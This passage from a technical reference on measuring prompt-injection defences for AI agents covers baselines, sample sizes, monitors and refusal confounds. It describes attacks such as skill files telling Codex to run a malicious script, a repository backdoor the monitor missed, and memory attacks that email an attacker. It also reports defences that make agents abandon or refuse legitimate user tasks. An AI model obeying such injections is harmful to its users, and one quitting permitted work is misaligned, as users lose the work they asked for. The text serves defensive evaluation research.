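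To test the rules, they gave the coding agent Codex a set of skills (reusable instruction files) and added a line to each telling the agent to run a malicious script. They ran five different attacks five times each. They used newer models elsewhere in the study, but chose GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for this experiment because another group had reported a high attack success rate for it. The benchmark writes a marker file whenever the script runs, so they could tell without the monitor whether the agent had run it.

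The agent ran the script in 18 of the 25 runs, and the monitor caught 14 of those 18, or 78%. Dividing by all 25 runs would give 56%, but this wrongly counts as misses the seven runs where the agent ignored the injection and the monitor had nothing to catch. Reporting that 21 of 25 runs ended without an undetected attack wrongly counts those seven runs as successes for the monitor.

Even the 78% depends on how often the model obeyed each attack. All four misses came from one attack, a backdoor that adds an attacker's address to a code repository's settings. The script makes that change inside the agent's workspace, where the rules permit it, so the monitor missed it every time. It caught all 14 cases of the other attacks. If a less easily hijacked model had ignored the backdoor and obeyed the other attacks just as often, the same monitor would have scored 100%.

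Reporting results separately for each attack avoids this problem, but it requires several successes per attack, which a robust model may never produce. A scripted agent would have produced 25 harmful runs out of 25.

### The case for the model that will be deployed

A developer about to release an agent wants to know how much a defence adds to that agent. A result from an easily hijacked model can be a poor guide, as an extra test in *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) shows. *RAISED* trains a model to respond to text containing an injection as the original model responded to the same text without one. The main tests used two open models, Gemma-4-12B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B. The extra test used Qwen3.8-27B, chosen because attacks on it seldom succeeded even without a defence.

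The table gives their AgentDojo results for Gemma and Qwen as percentages. The markers, the repeated request and the detector are the kinds of defence described earlier, and SecAlign++ is an older method of defensive training.

| Defence | Gemma: ASR | Gemma: user tasks, no attack | Gemma: user tasks, under attack | Qwen: ASR | Qwen: user tasks, no attack | Qwen: user tasks, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
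| none | 39.5 | 84.5 | 64.0 | 5.8 | 88.7 | 80.0 |
| markers around outside text | 43.9 | 80.4 | 55.8 | 0.9 | 89.7 | 85.4 |
| user's request repeated | 34.1 | 83.5 | 64.4 | 3.8 | 89.7 | 82.6 |
| detector | 16.1 | 84.5 | 42.9 | 2.7 | 88.7 | 58.6 |
| SecAlign++ | 1.1 | 77.3 | 74.8 | 1.9 | 88.7 | 84.2 |
| RAISED | 1.0 | 83.5 | 80.5 | 0.9 | 87.3 | 84.1 |

Dhouib and colleagues added Qwen to test whether their training still helps when the starting rate is low, and it does. But the markers, which need no training, did equally well on Qwen's ASR. On a second benchmark, AgentDyn, the training did slightly better, at 0.1% against 0.5%. A tester with only the Gemma results would have dismissed the markers, since Gemma's ASR was higher with them than without.

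Whether the detector is worth using can depend on the model. Under attack, it reduced user task completion by about 21 points on each model, but it lowered ASR by 23 points on Gemma and only 3 on Qwen. A developer might accept that loss on Gemma, but it seems too large for the benefit on Qwen.

Testing on an easily hijacked model can also exaggerate how much a defence harms performance. SecAlign++ lowered Gemma's benign utility on AgentDojo by 7 points, and Dhouib and colleagues claim avoiding that loss as one of the main advantages of their own method. SecAlign++ did not lower Qwen's benign utility on AgentDojo. Repeating the user's request cut Gemma's score on a separate function-calling benchmark from 57% to 33%, while Qwen's fell only from 50% to 46%.

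Attacks on the deployed model may succeed too rarely for a test to measure anything. The developer may also replace the model a few months after the test, and the result would then apply to an agent that nobody runs any more.

### How many runs a low baseline needs

Suppose a test compares p₁, the attack success rate with the defence off, with p₂, the rate with it on. A standard approximation gives the number of runs needed in each arm, meaning each side of the comparison:

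n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)². The 1.960 limits false positives to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size.

If a defence cuts the rate from 40% to 10%, the bracket is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33 and the squared difference is 0.09, so each arm needs about 29 runs. If it cuts the rate from 4% to 1%, the bracket is 0.0483 and the squared difference is only 0.0009:

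| ASR, defence off | ASR, defence on | Relative reduction | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 75% | 29 |
| 4% | 1% | 75% | about 420 |
| 1% | 0.25% | 75% | about 1,730 |

The defence removes three-quarters of the successful attacks in every row. Because of the floor effect, showing this reduction takes many more trials as the starting rate falls.

A low baseline is still workable if the benchmark is large. Detecting Qwen's fall from 5.8% to 0.9% takes about 210 runs per arm, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues count 949 attack cases in AgentDojo. Ranking two good defences takes many more runs. A tester would need about 2,160 per arm to distinguish Qwen's 1.9% with SecAlign++ from its 0.9% with RAISED. Dhouib and colleagues trained each of these defences three times, which triples the number of runs, but the extra runs repeat the same cases.

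Small tests often end with no successful attacks. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n. So 40 runs without a success are compatible with a true rate as high as 7.5%, and claiming a rate below 1% takes about 300 such runs. By the same bound, the 32 runs in which Bühler and colleagues saw no false alarms are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as about 9%.

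Leong ran each combination of model and defence 40 times and reports that this gives the test little statistical power. If the true attack success rates are 10% without the defence and 0% with it, the test has only a 21% chance of detecting the difference. When no attacks succeed in the 40 defended runs, at least six must succeed in the 40 undefended runs for the difference to be significant, and a 10% rate rarely produces that many.

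All these calculations assume independent runs, which agent benchmarks rarely provide. AgentDojo reuses each injected task with many user tasks, so one badly written injected task can fail dozens of times. Leong ran the open models at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, and nearly every group of 40 runs ended with either 0 or 40 successes. Forty nearly identical runs show that the result is stable under those exact conditions, but not how the defence would do with a different injection.

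Running the same cases in both arms helps a little, because the tester can look directly at the cases whose outcome changed. The number of these cases indicates the strength of the evidence better than the total number of runs does.

### Pooled baselines

Testing several models avoids dependence on one, but an average over them may describe none of them. Leong ran the memory attack on nine open models with six defences. One defence, Prompt Hardening, adds four security rules to the system prompt, including a ban on sending email to addresses the user didn't supply. Another, Memory Sandbox, removes the tool that reads back stored memories. The figures are attack success rates:

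| Models | No defence | Prompt Hardening | Memory Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| all nine, pooled | 88.6% | 77.8% | 11.1% |
| seven models with stable results | 99.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Attacks failed once in 280 runs on seven of the models, never on an eighth, and every time on QwQ-32B. The pooled baseline attack success rate of 88.6% is below 100% almost entirely because of QwQ-32B.

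Prompt Hardening's pooled gain of 11 points comes entirely from Qwen-3.5-122B, as the other eight models showed no reduction. The Qwen-3.5-122B result did not reproduce in a later software environment, so Leong treats that result as fragile and reports the figures for the seven stable models next to the pooled ones. A reader who saw only the pooled row might add the four rules to an agent and expect some protection.

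With Memory Sandbox on, no attack succeeded on eight models and every attack succeeded on QwQ-32B, so the pooled row, which shows roughly one attack in nine succeeding, is misleading here too. No attack had succeeded on QwQ-32B with the defence off. Without the recall tool, the model searched the document store again and rebuilt the attacker's instruction from the original text. This result didn't reproduce after a restart either, but three other models, which Leong reached through a hosted service, got around the defence the same way.

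Selection also affects the baseline. Leong first screened 18 open models and chose the nine from the 11 that carried out the attack in every screening run. The attack success rate in screening averaged about 64% across all 18. Leong also left out two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, because attacks on them never succeeded during screening, so a defence would have nothing to reduce. This is a sensible way to study defences, but the near-100% baseline is a result of the selection and can't be used to estimate how vulnerable open models are.

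### Borrowed baselines

Bhagwatkar and colleagues report an undefended ASR of 57.7% in their GPT-4o table, which supplied this reference's first comparison of a tool filter with a detector. For the four rows marked with an asterisk (two versions of MELON, PromptArmor and CaMeL), they copied the figures from the original papers because they could not fully reproduce the published results.

The 57.7% is therefore not the undefended baseline for those four rows. The other groups ran their own undefended agents, perhaps with a different version of the benchmark or of GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated several times under the same name. Subtracting MELON's copied 0.95% from 57.7% would give an effect that nobody measured.

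The ranking is fragile for the same reason. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' Sanitizer has an ASR of 0%, compared with copied figures of 0.47% for PromptArmor and 0.95% for MELON. Under attack, the agent completed 69.2% of user tasks with the Sanitizer and 68.7% with PromptArmor. The ASR gaps are within the run-to-run variation that Jia and colleagues measured, so they are too small to rank defences that different groups tested separately. The copied PromptArmor row has no figure for benign utility.

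Even the undefended figure may be second-hand. It matches, to the first decimal place, a figure that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, and separate batches of runs would rarely agree so closely.

Weng and colleagues ran eight rival defences themselves on one model and one set of cases, using the original code where they could. This gives every defence the same baseline. However, a rival may perform below its best if the testers adapted it badly to the new benchmark. Printing each defence's published figure next to the new one would let readers notice when this has happened.

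### Low success from weak capability

An agent may also escape an attack because it isn't capable enough to carry out the injected task. Nemotron, the other model in the main tests of Dhouib and colleagues, had an undefended ASR of 11.7% on AgentDojo, which makes Nemotron look far more robust than Gemma, at 39.5%. But without an attack, Nemotron completed only 48.5% of the user tasks, compared with Gemma's 84.5%. An agent that fails at about half of its ordinary tasks will probably fail at many injected tasks too.

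On InjecAgent, an older benchmark with fixed tool results, the order is reversed. Attacks succeeded in 26.7% of the basic cases on Nemotron and 1.0% on Gemma. This is probably because Nemotron follows injections readily when doing so takes little skill, and many of these attacks need only a single call to the attacker's tool. Dhouib and colleagues did not score adoption and completion separately across the benchmarks, so other differences between the attacks may have contributed.

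The distinction matters when a developer upgrades the model. Suppose two agents each adopt half of the injections they read, and one completes 90% of the tasks it adopts while the other completes 25%. Their attack success rates are 45% and 12.5%. If the second agent gets a more competent model that is just as likely to adopt injections, its attack success rate could more than triple even though its defence hasn't changed.

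AgentDojo's control, in which the user asks for the injected task, helps to find such cases. An agent that can't do the task for its user won't do it for an attacker either. (A refusal would also lower the control's result, so the tester has to read some of the failed runs.)

A defence can itself create this kind of weakness. In one experiment, Dhouib and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma in the ordinary way on examples containing injections. Its ASR on AgentDyn fell from 53.4% to 1.5%, but its benign utility also fell, from 61.7% to 17.5%. Some of their defended models began a task correctly and then stopped at a step that depended on guidance from a tool. In one case, the undefended model looked up a verification code with its tools and finished the task, while the defended model stopped and asked the user for the code.

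### The rest of the reference agent

A model's name doesn't fully identify a reference agent, because changing one setting can turn an easily hijacked model into one that never completes the attack. In Leong's screening, QwQ-32B carried out the attack with a context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) of 32,000 tokens, or word fragments. For the main experiment, Leong cut the window to 16,000 tokens. The model then drafted the email to the attacker but never sent it, so its ASR was 0%.

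The wording of the user task can have a similar effect. In Leong's test, the user asks only for a draft. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 each sent nothing to the attacker in 40 runs, but they hardly sent any email at all, so this is weak evidence of resistance. In a small exploratory follow-up, the user supplied the text and asked the agent to send it, and the models sent mail to the attacker in 20 of 20, 5 of 20 and 6 of 20 runs, respectively.

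Details of the tools also affect the results. Leong's drafting tool returns a message that prompts the agent to call the sending tool next. The message doesn't mention the attacker, but an agent might send less without it. An earlier test of 21 commercial models had a more basic fault. Its attacks failed because the malicious document was not in the store that the agents searched. A tester who finds a baseline of zero should first check the logs for whether the agent read the injection.

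Providers of commercial models may train them to resist injections and may also filter their inputs and outputs, often without publishing the details. A tester can't switch these protections off. For such a model, "undefended" means "without an added defence", which is how Chang and colleagues describe their baseline for GPT-5.6-Luna. The test then measures what the new defence adds to the provider's protection. If both catch the same attacks, the new defence will look nearly useless, though it might help a great deal on an open model without a filter.

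The provider can also change this layer between the two arms of a test. Running both arms on the same day, with the cases interleaved, reduces that risk. Results can also vary with the route to the model. When Leong reached Claude Haiku 4.5 through Amazon's Bedrock service, the model stored a security warning in place of the attacker's rule. Through another interface, it stored the rule in most runs. The surrounding program also differed between the two experiments, so a provider's filter may not be the cause, but a reader could not predict the result from the model's name alone.

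An open model run on the tester's own machine has no outside filter and changes only if the tester changes it. It may still have had defensive training, which stays in its weights.

### When the model and the defence interact

The same defence can affect models differently, so the choice of reference agent matters for more than the number of runs. Results for markers around outside text show this. Markers lowered ASR by 16 points on GPT-4o in the comparison by Bhagwatkar and colleagues. On GPT-4o-mini, Weng and colleagues measured an ASR of 34.7% with markers and 28.8% without. Dhouib and colleagues found that ASR rose on Gemma, barely changed on Nemotron, and fell to nearly zero on Qwen. The increases are small enough to be chance, and the first two studies used different attacks. But Dhouib and colleagues tested Gemma and Qwen on the same benchmark, so the difference between those models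 is hard to attribute to the test.

Chang and colleagues show how a model that resists the standard attacks can make every defence look alike. On their 40 original AgentDojo cases, GPT-5.6-Luna had an ASR of 0% without an added defence and with each of the four defences they tried. They then kept the same model under test and used a language model to rewrite each case so that the injection stayed on the user's topic, applied only under a stated condition, and changed the content of an action without adding a new one.

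Seven of the 40 attacks (17.5%) succeeded on the rewritten cases without an added defence. CaMeL, in which one model plans the work from the user's request and another handles outside data, let one through. A small detector and PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and delete injections, each let three through. With MELON, eight succeeded.

MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request hidden, and treats tool calls that appear in both runs as signs of an injection. It probably failed here because the rewritten injections are conditional. An instruction that applies only when the user asks for a payment does nothing when the request is hidden, so the two runs share no suspicious call. Weng and colleagues had found that MELON stopped attacks on GPT-4o-mini better than any other defence they tested, with an ASR of 1.6%, although the agent completed only 10.9% of user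 tasks under attack. The two studies used different models and different attacks, so we can't tell from their results how much each difference contributed to MELON's decline.

Forty cases is also a small sample. Seven successes against eight is no real difference, seven against three could easily be chance, and seven against one just misses the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.057 in Fisher's exact test, if the runs are independent). The effects on user tasks are much clearer. The detector and PromptArmor had the same ASR, but the agent completed 40% of user tasks with the detector and 90% with PromptArmor. With CaMeL it completed 27.5%.

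Chang and colleagues also tested Meta SecAlign-70B, an open model trained to resist prompt injection. Seven of the 40 attacks succeeded on it, the same number as on Luna. The right comparison for SecAlign-70B is the same model before that training, so the tie with Luna doesn't mean that the training failed.

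## How refusals distort the measured effect of a defence

When an attack fails, the attack success rate (ASR) doesn't show what the agent did instead. In the inbox example, an assistant that never forwards the file may have ignored the stranger's email, or it may have stopped working altogether. A defence can look effective because the model would have refused the injected task anyway, or because the defence makes the agent refuse almost everything.

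### Five ways for an attack to fail

| What the agent does | In the inbox example | User's task | What the failed attack is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignores the injection | writes the summary and forwards nothing | done | resistance, if the agent read the email |
| names the injection and continues | writes the summary and warns the user about the email | done | recognition of this injection |
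| declines the injected task as harmful | objects to sharing private files, then writes the summary | usually done | a judgement about the action, whoever asked for it |
| abandons everything | reports a security problem and stops | not done | resistance, paid for with the user's task |
| fails for another reason | makes an invalid tool call or runs out of steps | usually not done | nothing about resistance |

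ASR counts all five as the same result. Utility under attack separates the agents that finish the summary from those that don't. Neither metric distinguishes an agent that ignored the email from one that refuses to share private files with anyone, so the tester has to read the agent's text or try a different injected task.

The agent's text can also mislead, because agents sometimes object to an instruction and then carry it out. Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, tested the open model Qwen-2.5-14B on 576 attack cases in AgentDojo's banking environment, and 97.4% of the attacks hijacked it. In 6.2% of the hijacked runs (about 35 of 561), the model objected in its reasoning before complying. In 66.1% it showed no hesitation, and in 10.9% it acknowledged the injection or treated the attacker's action as part of the user's request.

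These percentages are rough because Zhu and colleagues sorted the runs by searching for fixed words such as "suspicious" and "should not", which would also match "This should not take long". But the pattern was similar on all nine models they tested, and agents voiced resistance in 4% to 9% of hijacked runs. A scorer that looked for objections in the text would record those runs as failed attacks, although the agent had done what the attacker wanted.

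An attacker may also want the agent to stop working. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents that type commands into a terminal, with 40 user tasks and 56 attacks. Among the refusals it examined, some came from agents that believed an injected business rule forbidding the work, and others from agents that believed a false error message about a missing file. These refusals are successful attacks if the attacker wants to prevent the work. Other agents stopped because they lacked a permission or because the test environment had really failed, and those refusals provide no evidence about injections.

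### Why refusing a harmful action is not resistance

A model may refuse a request because of the action and not because of who asked for it, as with the 0% that Fokou measured on three real models. A model that refuses a stranger's request to delete every file may still move tomorrow's meeting if the same stranger asks.

How much refusals distort a test depends on its design. If the tester reports only the result with the defence on, the defence gets credit for every task the model would have refused without it. If the tester reports results with and without the defence, refusals lower both attack success rates, which leaves less room for the defence to show a reduction (the floor effect).

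Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, tested whether models that reject standard injected tasks also reject ones that stay close to the user's request. Their benchmark, NTBench, starts from an ordinary task and a correct answer. A language model then proposes targets for the attacker that keep most of the answer but change something important. In one example, the user wants a public announcement of a workshop that starts at 10 a.m. An incorrect target moves the start to 11 a.m., and a harmful target adds the organiser's private phone number. Gong and colleagues compared these with fixed targets unrelated to the task, such as showing an error message or praising a product.

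Each model faced the same attacks, which the researchers had fixed in advance, with three attempts per sample. ASR@3 is the share of samples on which at least one of the three attempts succeeded. The table gives ASR@3 on language tasks, in which the model answers a question about a document, summarises it, or completes a piece of code:

| Model | Fixed targets | Incorrect near-task targets | Harmful near-task targets |
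|---|---|---|---|
| Meta SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |

Tests on fixed targets alone would suggest that Meta SecAlign-70B's defensive training had taught it to resist nearly everything. Allowing three attempts doesn't explain the increase, because the model's rates with a single attempt are 1.1%, 17.8% and 8.5%.

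The models seem to reject instructions that have nothing to do with the user's request and accept many that look like part of it. This explains why they reject the fixed targets better than harmfulness does, because many of the fixed targets are harmless, and the harmful near-task targets succeeded more often than the fixed ones on every model.

Harm may still have some effect. On every model, the harmful targets succeeded less often than the incorrect ones. The gap is clearest on Claude Opus 5, where harmful targets succeeded 4.1% of the time, close to the 2.4% for fixed targets and far below the 19.2% for incorrect ones. A model that declined harmful actions but didn't recognise injections would produce this pattern. However, the harmful targets were also less similar to the correct answers, as measured using the probability a language model assigns to each text, and this could also explain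 the gap. To separate the two explanations, a tester would need counts of refusals, or harmful and incorrect targets matched for similarity.

Some of the targets were faulty, but too few to explain a rise from 3.2% to 36.7%. Human experts reviewed a sample from the language tasks and confirmed that 91.3% of the incorrect targets contained an error and that 86.7% of the harmful ones were harmful.

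Agents with tools showed a similar gap. On AgentDojo, Meta SecAlign-70B had an ASR@3 of 1.6% for fixed targets, 21.5% for incorrect ones and 5.2% for harmful ones. In one banking task, the user wants to set up a recurring payment of 50, and the harmful target raises it to 51. The three rates are less comparable here than on language tasks because a near-task attack counts as successful when the agent makes the matching tool call, while a fixed-target attack has to pass AgentDojo's own check on the environment. Gong and colleagues also discarded near-task attacks that another model, Qwen3.8-27B, couldn't carry out when they told it to.

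Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of Meta SecAlign's training by running their own attacks on the same models with and without it. The training cut ASR from 29.6% to 7.8% on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and from 25.8% to 11.5% on an 8-billion-parameter one. Running the same pairs of models on NTBench would show whether the training also helps against near-task attacks.

### What a low refusal rate can hide

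Nguyen and colleagues report a refusal rate for each of their 19 models, which few benchmarks do. It averages 0.3% and never exceeds 1.0%. The rate excludes most of the relevant behaviour, so a low value doesn't mean that refusals hardly affect ASR in this benchmark.

GPT-4o-mini labelled each run as compromised, not compromised or an outright refusal. Its instructions define an outright refusal as declining to complete the task, so an agent that declines the injected task and finishes the user's work belongs under "not compromised". GPT-4o-mini also had to record separately whether the agent rejected the injection at any point. Outright refusals and rejected injections seem to have been mixed up, because one published example counts as a refusal although the agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, rejected an instruction to enable remote access and went on writing documentation.

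In practice, the rate seems to count mostly abandoned tasks. Of 100 refusals in an earlier set of 37,836 runs, 98 left the user's task unfinished. Nguyen and colleagues found 14 runs in which the agent explicitly recognised the injection, 13 of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent left the user's task unfinished in all 14.

Human annotators found many more rejected injections. They labelled a sample of runs "complied", "recognized-and-refused" or "unaffected", and 34 of the 211 runs with a clear majority label were "recognized-and-refused". The sample isn't representative, because some runs had a defence switched on and 100 of the original 219 came from cases on which three judging models had disagreed, whereas the judges disagreed on about 9% of all runs. Even if all 34 came from those 100 disputed runs, agents would have recognised and refused the injection in roughly 3% of all runs,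 about ten times the average refusal rate.

#### Two scorers

The benchmark also measures attack success in two ways. The judge rated 19.6% of attacks as successful on average, while fixed checks for traces such as a stolen file or a changed password gave 15.4%. Across all runs, with and without defences, the two measures disagreed in 10.8% of cases.

In about three-quarters of the disagreements, only the judge counted the attack as successful. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the disputed runs and found that the usual reason was partial compliance, in which the agent starts on the attacker's task but leaves no trace that the checks detect. When only the checks counted a success, the agent had typically run an ordinary command that happened to match one of them. The choice of scorer can change the ranking of models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest ASR by the judge's count, at 3.2%, but its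 ASR by the checks was 11.4%, twice that of GPT-5-Nano.

The judge probably misses successful attacks as well. In the human-labelled sample, it failed to flag 24 of the 60 runs in which people said the agent had complied. A defence that changes how agents write about injections could therefore change the judge's count without changing what the agents do. A majority vote of three judging models agreed with people much more closely.

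#### Runs that ended early

Nguyen and colleagues warn that Claude Sonnet 4.6's 3.2% isn't a sign of robustness. Each task had a spending limit of $1 to $3, which the model often reached before finishing. An agent that stops halfway may never get to the injection or have no budget left to act on it. The limit probably affected the user's tasks too, since the model completed 62.5% of them when there was no attack, compared with 92.5% for GPT-5.

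A spending limit can also make a defence that stops no attacks look effective. If the defence adds text or extra model calls to every step and the tester counts their cost, runs hit the limit sooner and ASR falls. Reporting how many runs ended at the limit in each condition would reveal this.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of 8.4% and a refusal rate of 0.1%, but the share of user tasks it completed fell from 75.0% without attacks to 52.6% with them. Some of that fall may come from the mix of tasks, because not every attack fits every task. The rest would be runs that fall outside the recorded categories, in which the agent completed neither the attacker's task nor the user's and didn't announce a refusal.

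### Defences that make the agent quit

Some defences block attacks by making the agent quit, which also stops the user's task. *PIPETTE* (2026) presents a method that retrains an agent on varied attacks and teaches it to check that each action serves the user's request before taking it. The method includes this check because standard training can teach an agent to quit whenever data looks suspicious, as Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* explains.

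PIPETTE's developers compared it with several defences that need no training, including PromptGuard, a detector that discards any email or document it flags. The table shows the results for one attack on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, over 420 pairs of user task and injected task:

| Defence | Successful attacks | User tasks done under attack |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 1 (0.24%) | 68 (16.19%) |
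| CaMeL | 4 (0.95%) | 142 (33.81%) |
| PIPETTE | 6 (1.43%) | 244 (58.10%) |

By ASR alone, PromptGuard is the best of the three. It let through five fewer attacks than PIPETTE, but the agent also completed 176 fewer user tasks than it did with PIPETTE. In the inbox example, PromptGuard would discard the stranger's email and anything else in the same tool result. If the tool returns all of today's messages as one result, the assistant would have nothing left to summarise.

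A test without attacks wouldn't reveal this loss. On 97 clean tasks, the agent completed 63.9% with PromptGuard, 64.9% with PIPETTE and 61.9% with no defence. These results differ by only one to three tasks. The detector seldom flags clean data, so the loss occurs only when an injection is present.

PromptGuard's results on other attacks fit this explanation. It stopped two of the five attacks completely, and the agent then completed 18% to 20% of user tasks. Against two others it missed many injections, with ASRs of 20% and 31%, and the agent completed about 37% of user tasks. The user was better served when the detector missed the injection. (PromptGuard's lead over PIPETTE is limited to the attack in the table. Over all five, its average ASR was 10.3%, compared with 0.5% for PIPETTE.)

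*PromptArmor* (2025) defines its false positive rate as the share of clean tool results that the filter wrongly flags. As with Parallax, even a low rate per call adds up over a long task. A false alarm may do no harm if the filter only removes one sentence, but the task fails if the filter aborts the run.

#### Training that teaches the wrong cue

A model can learn to refuse for reasons unrelated to an attack. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, put two unrelated and harmless questions into one prompt and counted how often the model refused each. They used two methods of defensive training, StruQ and SecAlign. The questions in this table come from MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

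| Model | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Mistral | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Li and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which the attack often comes late in the prompt. A model can do well on such data by rejecting whatever comes late, without learning what an attack is. It would have a low ASR on any benchmark that places the injection after the user's request, but it would also reject the second request when a user asks for two things at once.

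The effect varies in strength. Llama 3 with SecAlign refused the second question in 34% of cases, and Llama 3 with StruQ refused it in 13% of cases on a set of 30 mathematics problems. These tests involve answering questions without tools, so they don't measure how often a trained agent would abandon a real task.

Li and colleagues also tested whether words common in attacks cause false refusals, but their evidence is weaker than their summary suggests. They report that a single such word raises false refusals by up to 50%. That figure comes from LakeraGuard, a commercial filter, which rejected 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of harmless prompts containing such words. The two sets also differ in other ways. When the researchers deleted the words, LakeraGuard still rejected 47.7% of those prompts, so the words account for only about 11 points of the 49-point difference. For ProtectAI's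 detector, the words account for 30 of 40 points, which is much better evidence that this filter reacts to vocabulary.

The same defence can raise user-task completion on one model and lower it on another. Nguyen and colleagues tested a prompt that tells the agent to follow only the original request, with a reminder after every tool output. The prompt cut mean ASR from 58.2% to 14.3% on tasks chosen because attacks on them often succeeded. User-task completion rose by 42 points on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and fell by 17 on Gemma 3 12B. The runs with and without the defence covered partly different tasks, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

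### When the attacking model refuses

Some testers have a language model write the injections, and that model may refuse too. If it does, the agent receives a weak attack or none, and the attack success rate without the defence falls for a reason unrelated to the agent.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes this problem in an iterative search. An attacking model proposes an injection, a second model scores the agent's response, and the attacker revises the injection. When GPT-5-mini was the attacker, 37% of outcomes were empty because it refused outright, and another 10% contained a written refusal instead of an attack. Sometimes it wrote an injection but included a warning to the agent that the text was malicious.

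The researchers then described the task to the attacking model as a defensive security assessment. They also told the scoring model to give the lowest scores to injections that the agent refused, which steered the search towards ones it would accept. Empty outcomes fell to 2%, but written refusals rose to 21%, so nearly a quarter of outcomes were still unusable.

Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 reduced refusals further and raised the ASR on Qwen3-4B from 10.7% to 45.2% for attacks meant to work across many tasks. GPT-5 is also a more capable attacker, so the drop in refusals explains only part of the increase, and possibly a small part.

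If the tester generates the attacks once and uses them with the defence on and off, the attacker's refusals lower both attack success rates. If the attacker writes new injections for each condition, it may refuse more often in one than in the other, which would bias the comparison. In either case, the tester should count empty injections separately from failed attacks.

### Correcting the baseline for refusals

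The direct-request control identifies the injected tasks that the model wouldn't do for anyone. The tester runs it with the same tools and system prompt, and the corrected rate uses only the tasks that the agent did:

corrected ASR = hijacks on tasks done at the user's request ÷ tasks done at the user's request

In an invented example with 100 injected tasks, the model does 20 when the user asks for them and declines the other 80 as harmful. When the tasks are injected instead, it does 3 of the 20 and none of the 80. Its ASR is 3% overall, but 15% on the tasks it does for the user. If an attacker can choose an innocent-looking task, 15% is the better guide to the risk.

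Suppose a defence reduces the 3 hijacks to 1. The overall rate falls from 3% to 1%, and the corrected rate from 15% to 5%. The correction increases the absolute reduction from 2 percentage points to 10 but leaves the relative reduction at 67%. It adds no evidence, because the test still compares three hijacks with one. With 3 hijacks in 20 tasks, the 95% interval for the corrected rate of 15% runs from about 3% to 38%.

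The correction saves money in a larger test because fewer runs are needed. On the full set, four out of five runs go to tasks that the model would refuse no matter who asked. Excluding those tasks turns a fall from 3% to 1% into a fall from 15% to 5%, which takes about 137 runs per arm to detect instead of about 765, by the approximation in the previous section.

The tester should choose the 20 tasks with the defence off and use the same 20 with it on. Suppose one attack succeeds with the defence on, and the defence also makes the model decline 10 of the tasks when the user asks for them. If the tester dropped those 10, the attack success rate would be 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 20, and the defence would look worse at stopping attacks than it is. The 10 new refusals make the model less useful to the user, and the tester should report them separately.

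Correcting for refusals can also reverse the ranking of two models. If a second model does 60 of the 100 tasks on request and injections hijack it on 6, its overall rate of 6% is higher than the first model's 3%, but its corrected rate of 10% is lower than the first model's 15%. Neither ranking is reliable, because the two corrected rates cover different tasks. A fair comparison uses only the tasks that both models do on request.

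#### Why the control is imperfect

A user has authority that a stranger lacks, so some actions are acceptable only when the user requests them. For example, the owner of a file can reasonably ask the model to send the file to an outside address. The same instruction in a stranger's email looks like theft, and the model may refuse it for that reason. Under the control, this refusal would count as resistance to injection. That is partly right, because the model took the source of the instruction into account. But it may have reacted only to the appearance of harm, in which case an email with a plausible reason for sending the file might succeed.

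The opposite error is also possible, because a model might decline a bare request from the user but comply when an injection presents the same action as a necessary step in the work. Nguyen and colleagues observed that GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as prerequisites for the user's task. Injections compromised it in 26.3% of runs, and it still finished the user's task in 94.3%. In the invented example, some of the 80 declined tasks could succeed this way, so the tester should attack those as well and report any hijacks separately.

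#### Other remedies

Harmless injected tasks, such as adding a calendar entry, avoid most harm-based refusals. But they measure whether the agent follows instructions from strangers, not whether it would do damage. A model might add a calendar entry and still refuse to forward a private file. Users would also want the agent to follow some harmless instructions in documents, and obeying those isn't a failure. A mix of harmless and harmful tasks, like CAISI's, tests for both, provided the tester reports each task's result separately.

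A model with less refusal training will attempt more of the harmful tasks. But developers may train models to refuse harmful requests and to distrust injected instructions together, so such a model may also have missed the training against injections. It would then have the same drawbacks as any other easily hijacked reference agent.

Refusal rates and utility under attack take almost no extra work to report, since the runs already exist. The definition of a refusal needs to separate declining the injected task from declining the user's. Utility under attack drops when agents quit, but it doesn't show why a task wasn't completed. In the PromptGuard test, 352 of the 420 user tasks weren't completed. Without any attack or defence, the same model fails about 38% of its tasks, which would be roughly 160 of the 420. The other 190 or so are the combined effect of the attack and the detector. Separating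 the agents that refused from those that had no data to work with would require the logs.

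## How the undefended rate changes with the attack and the number of attempts

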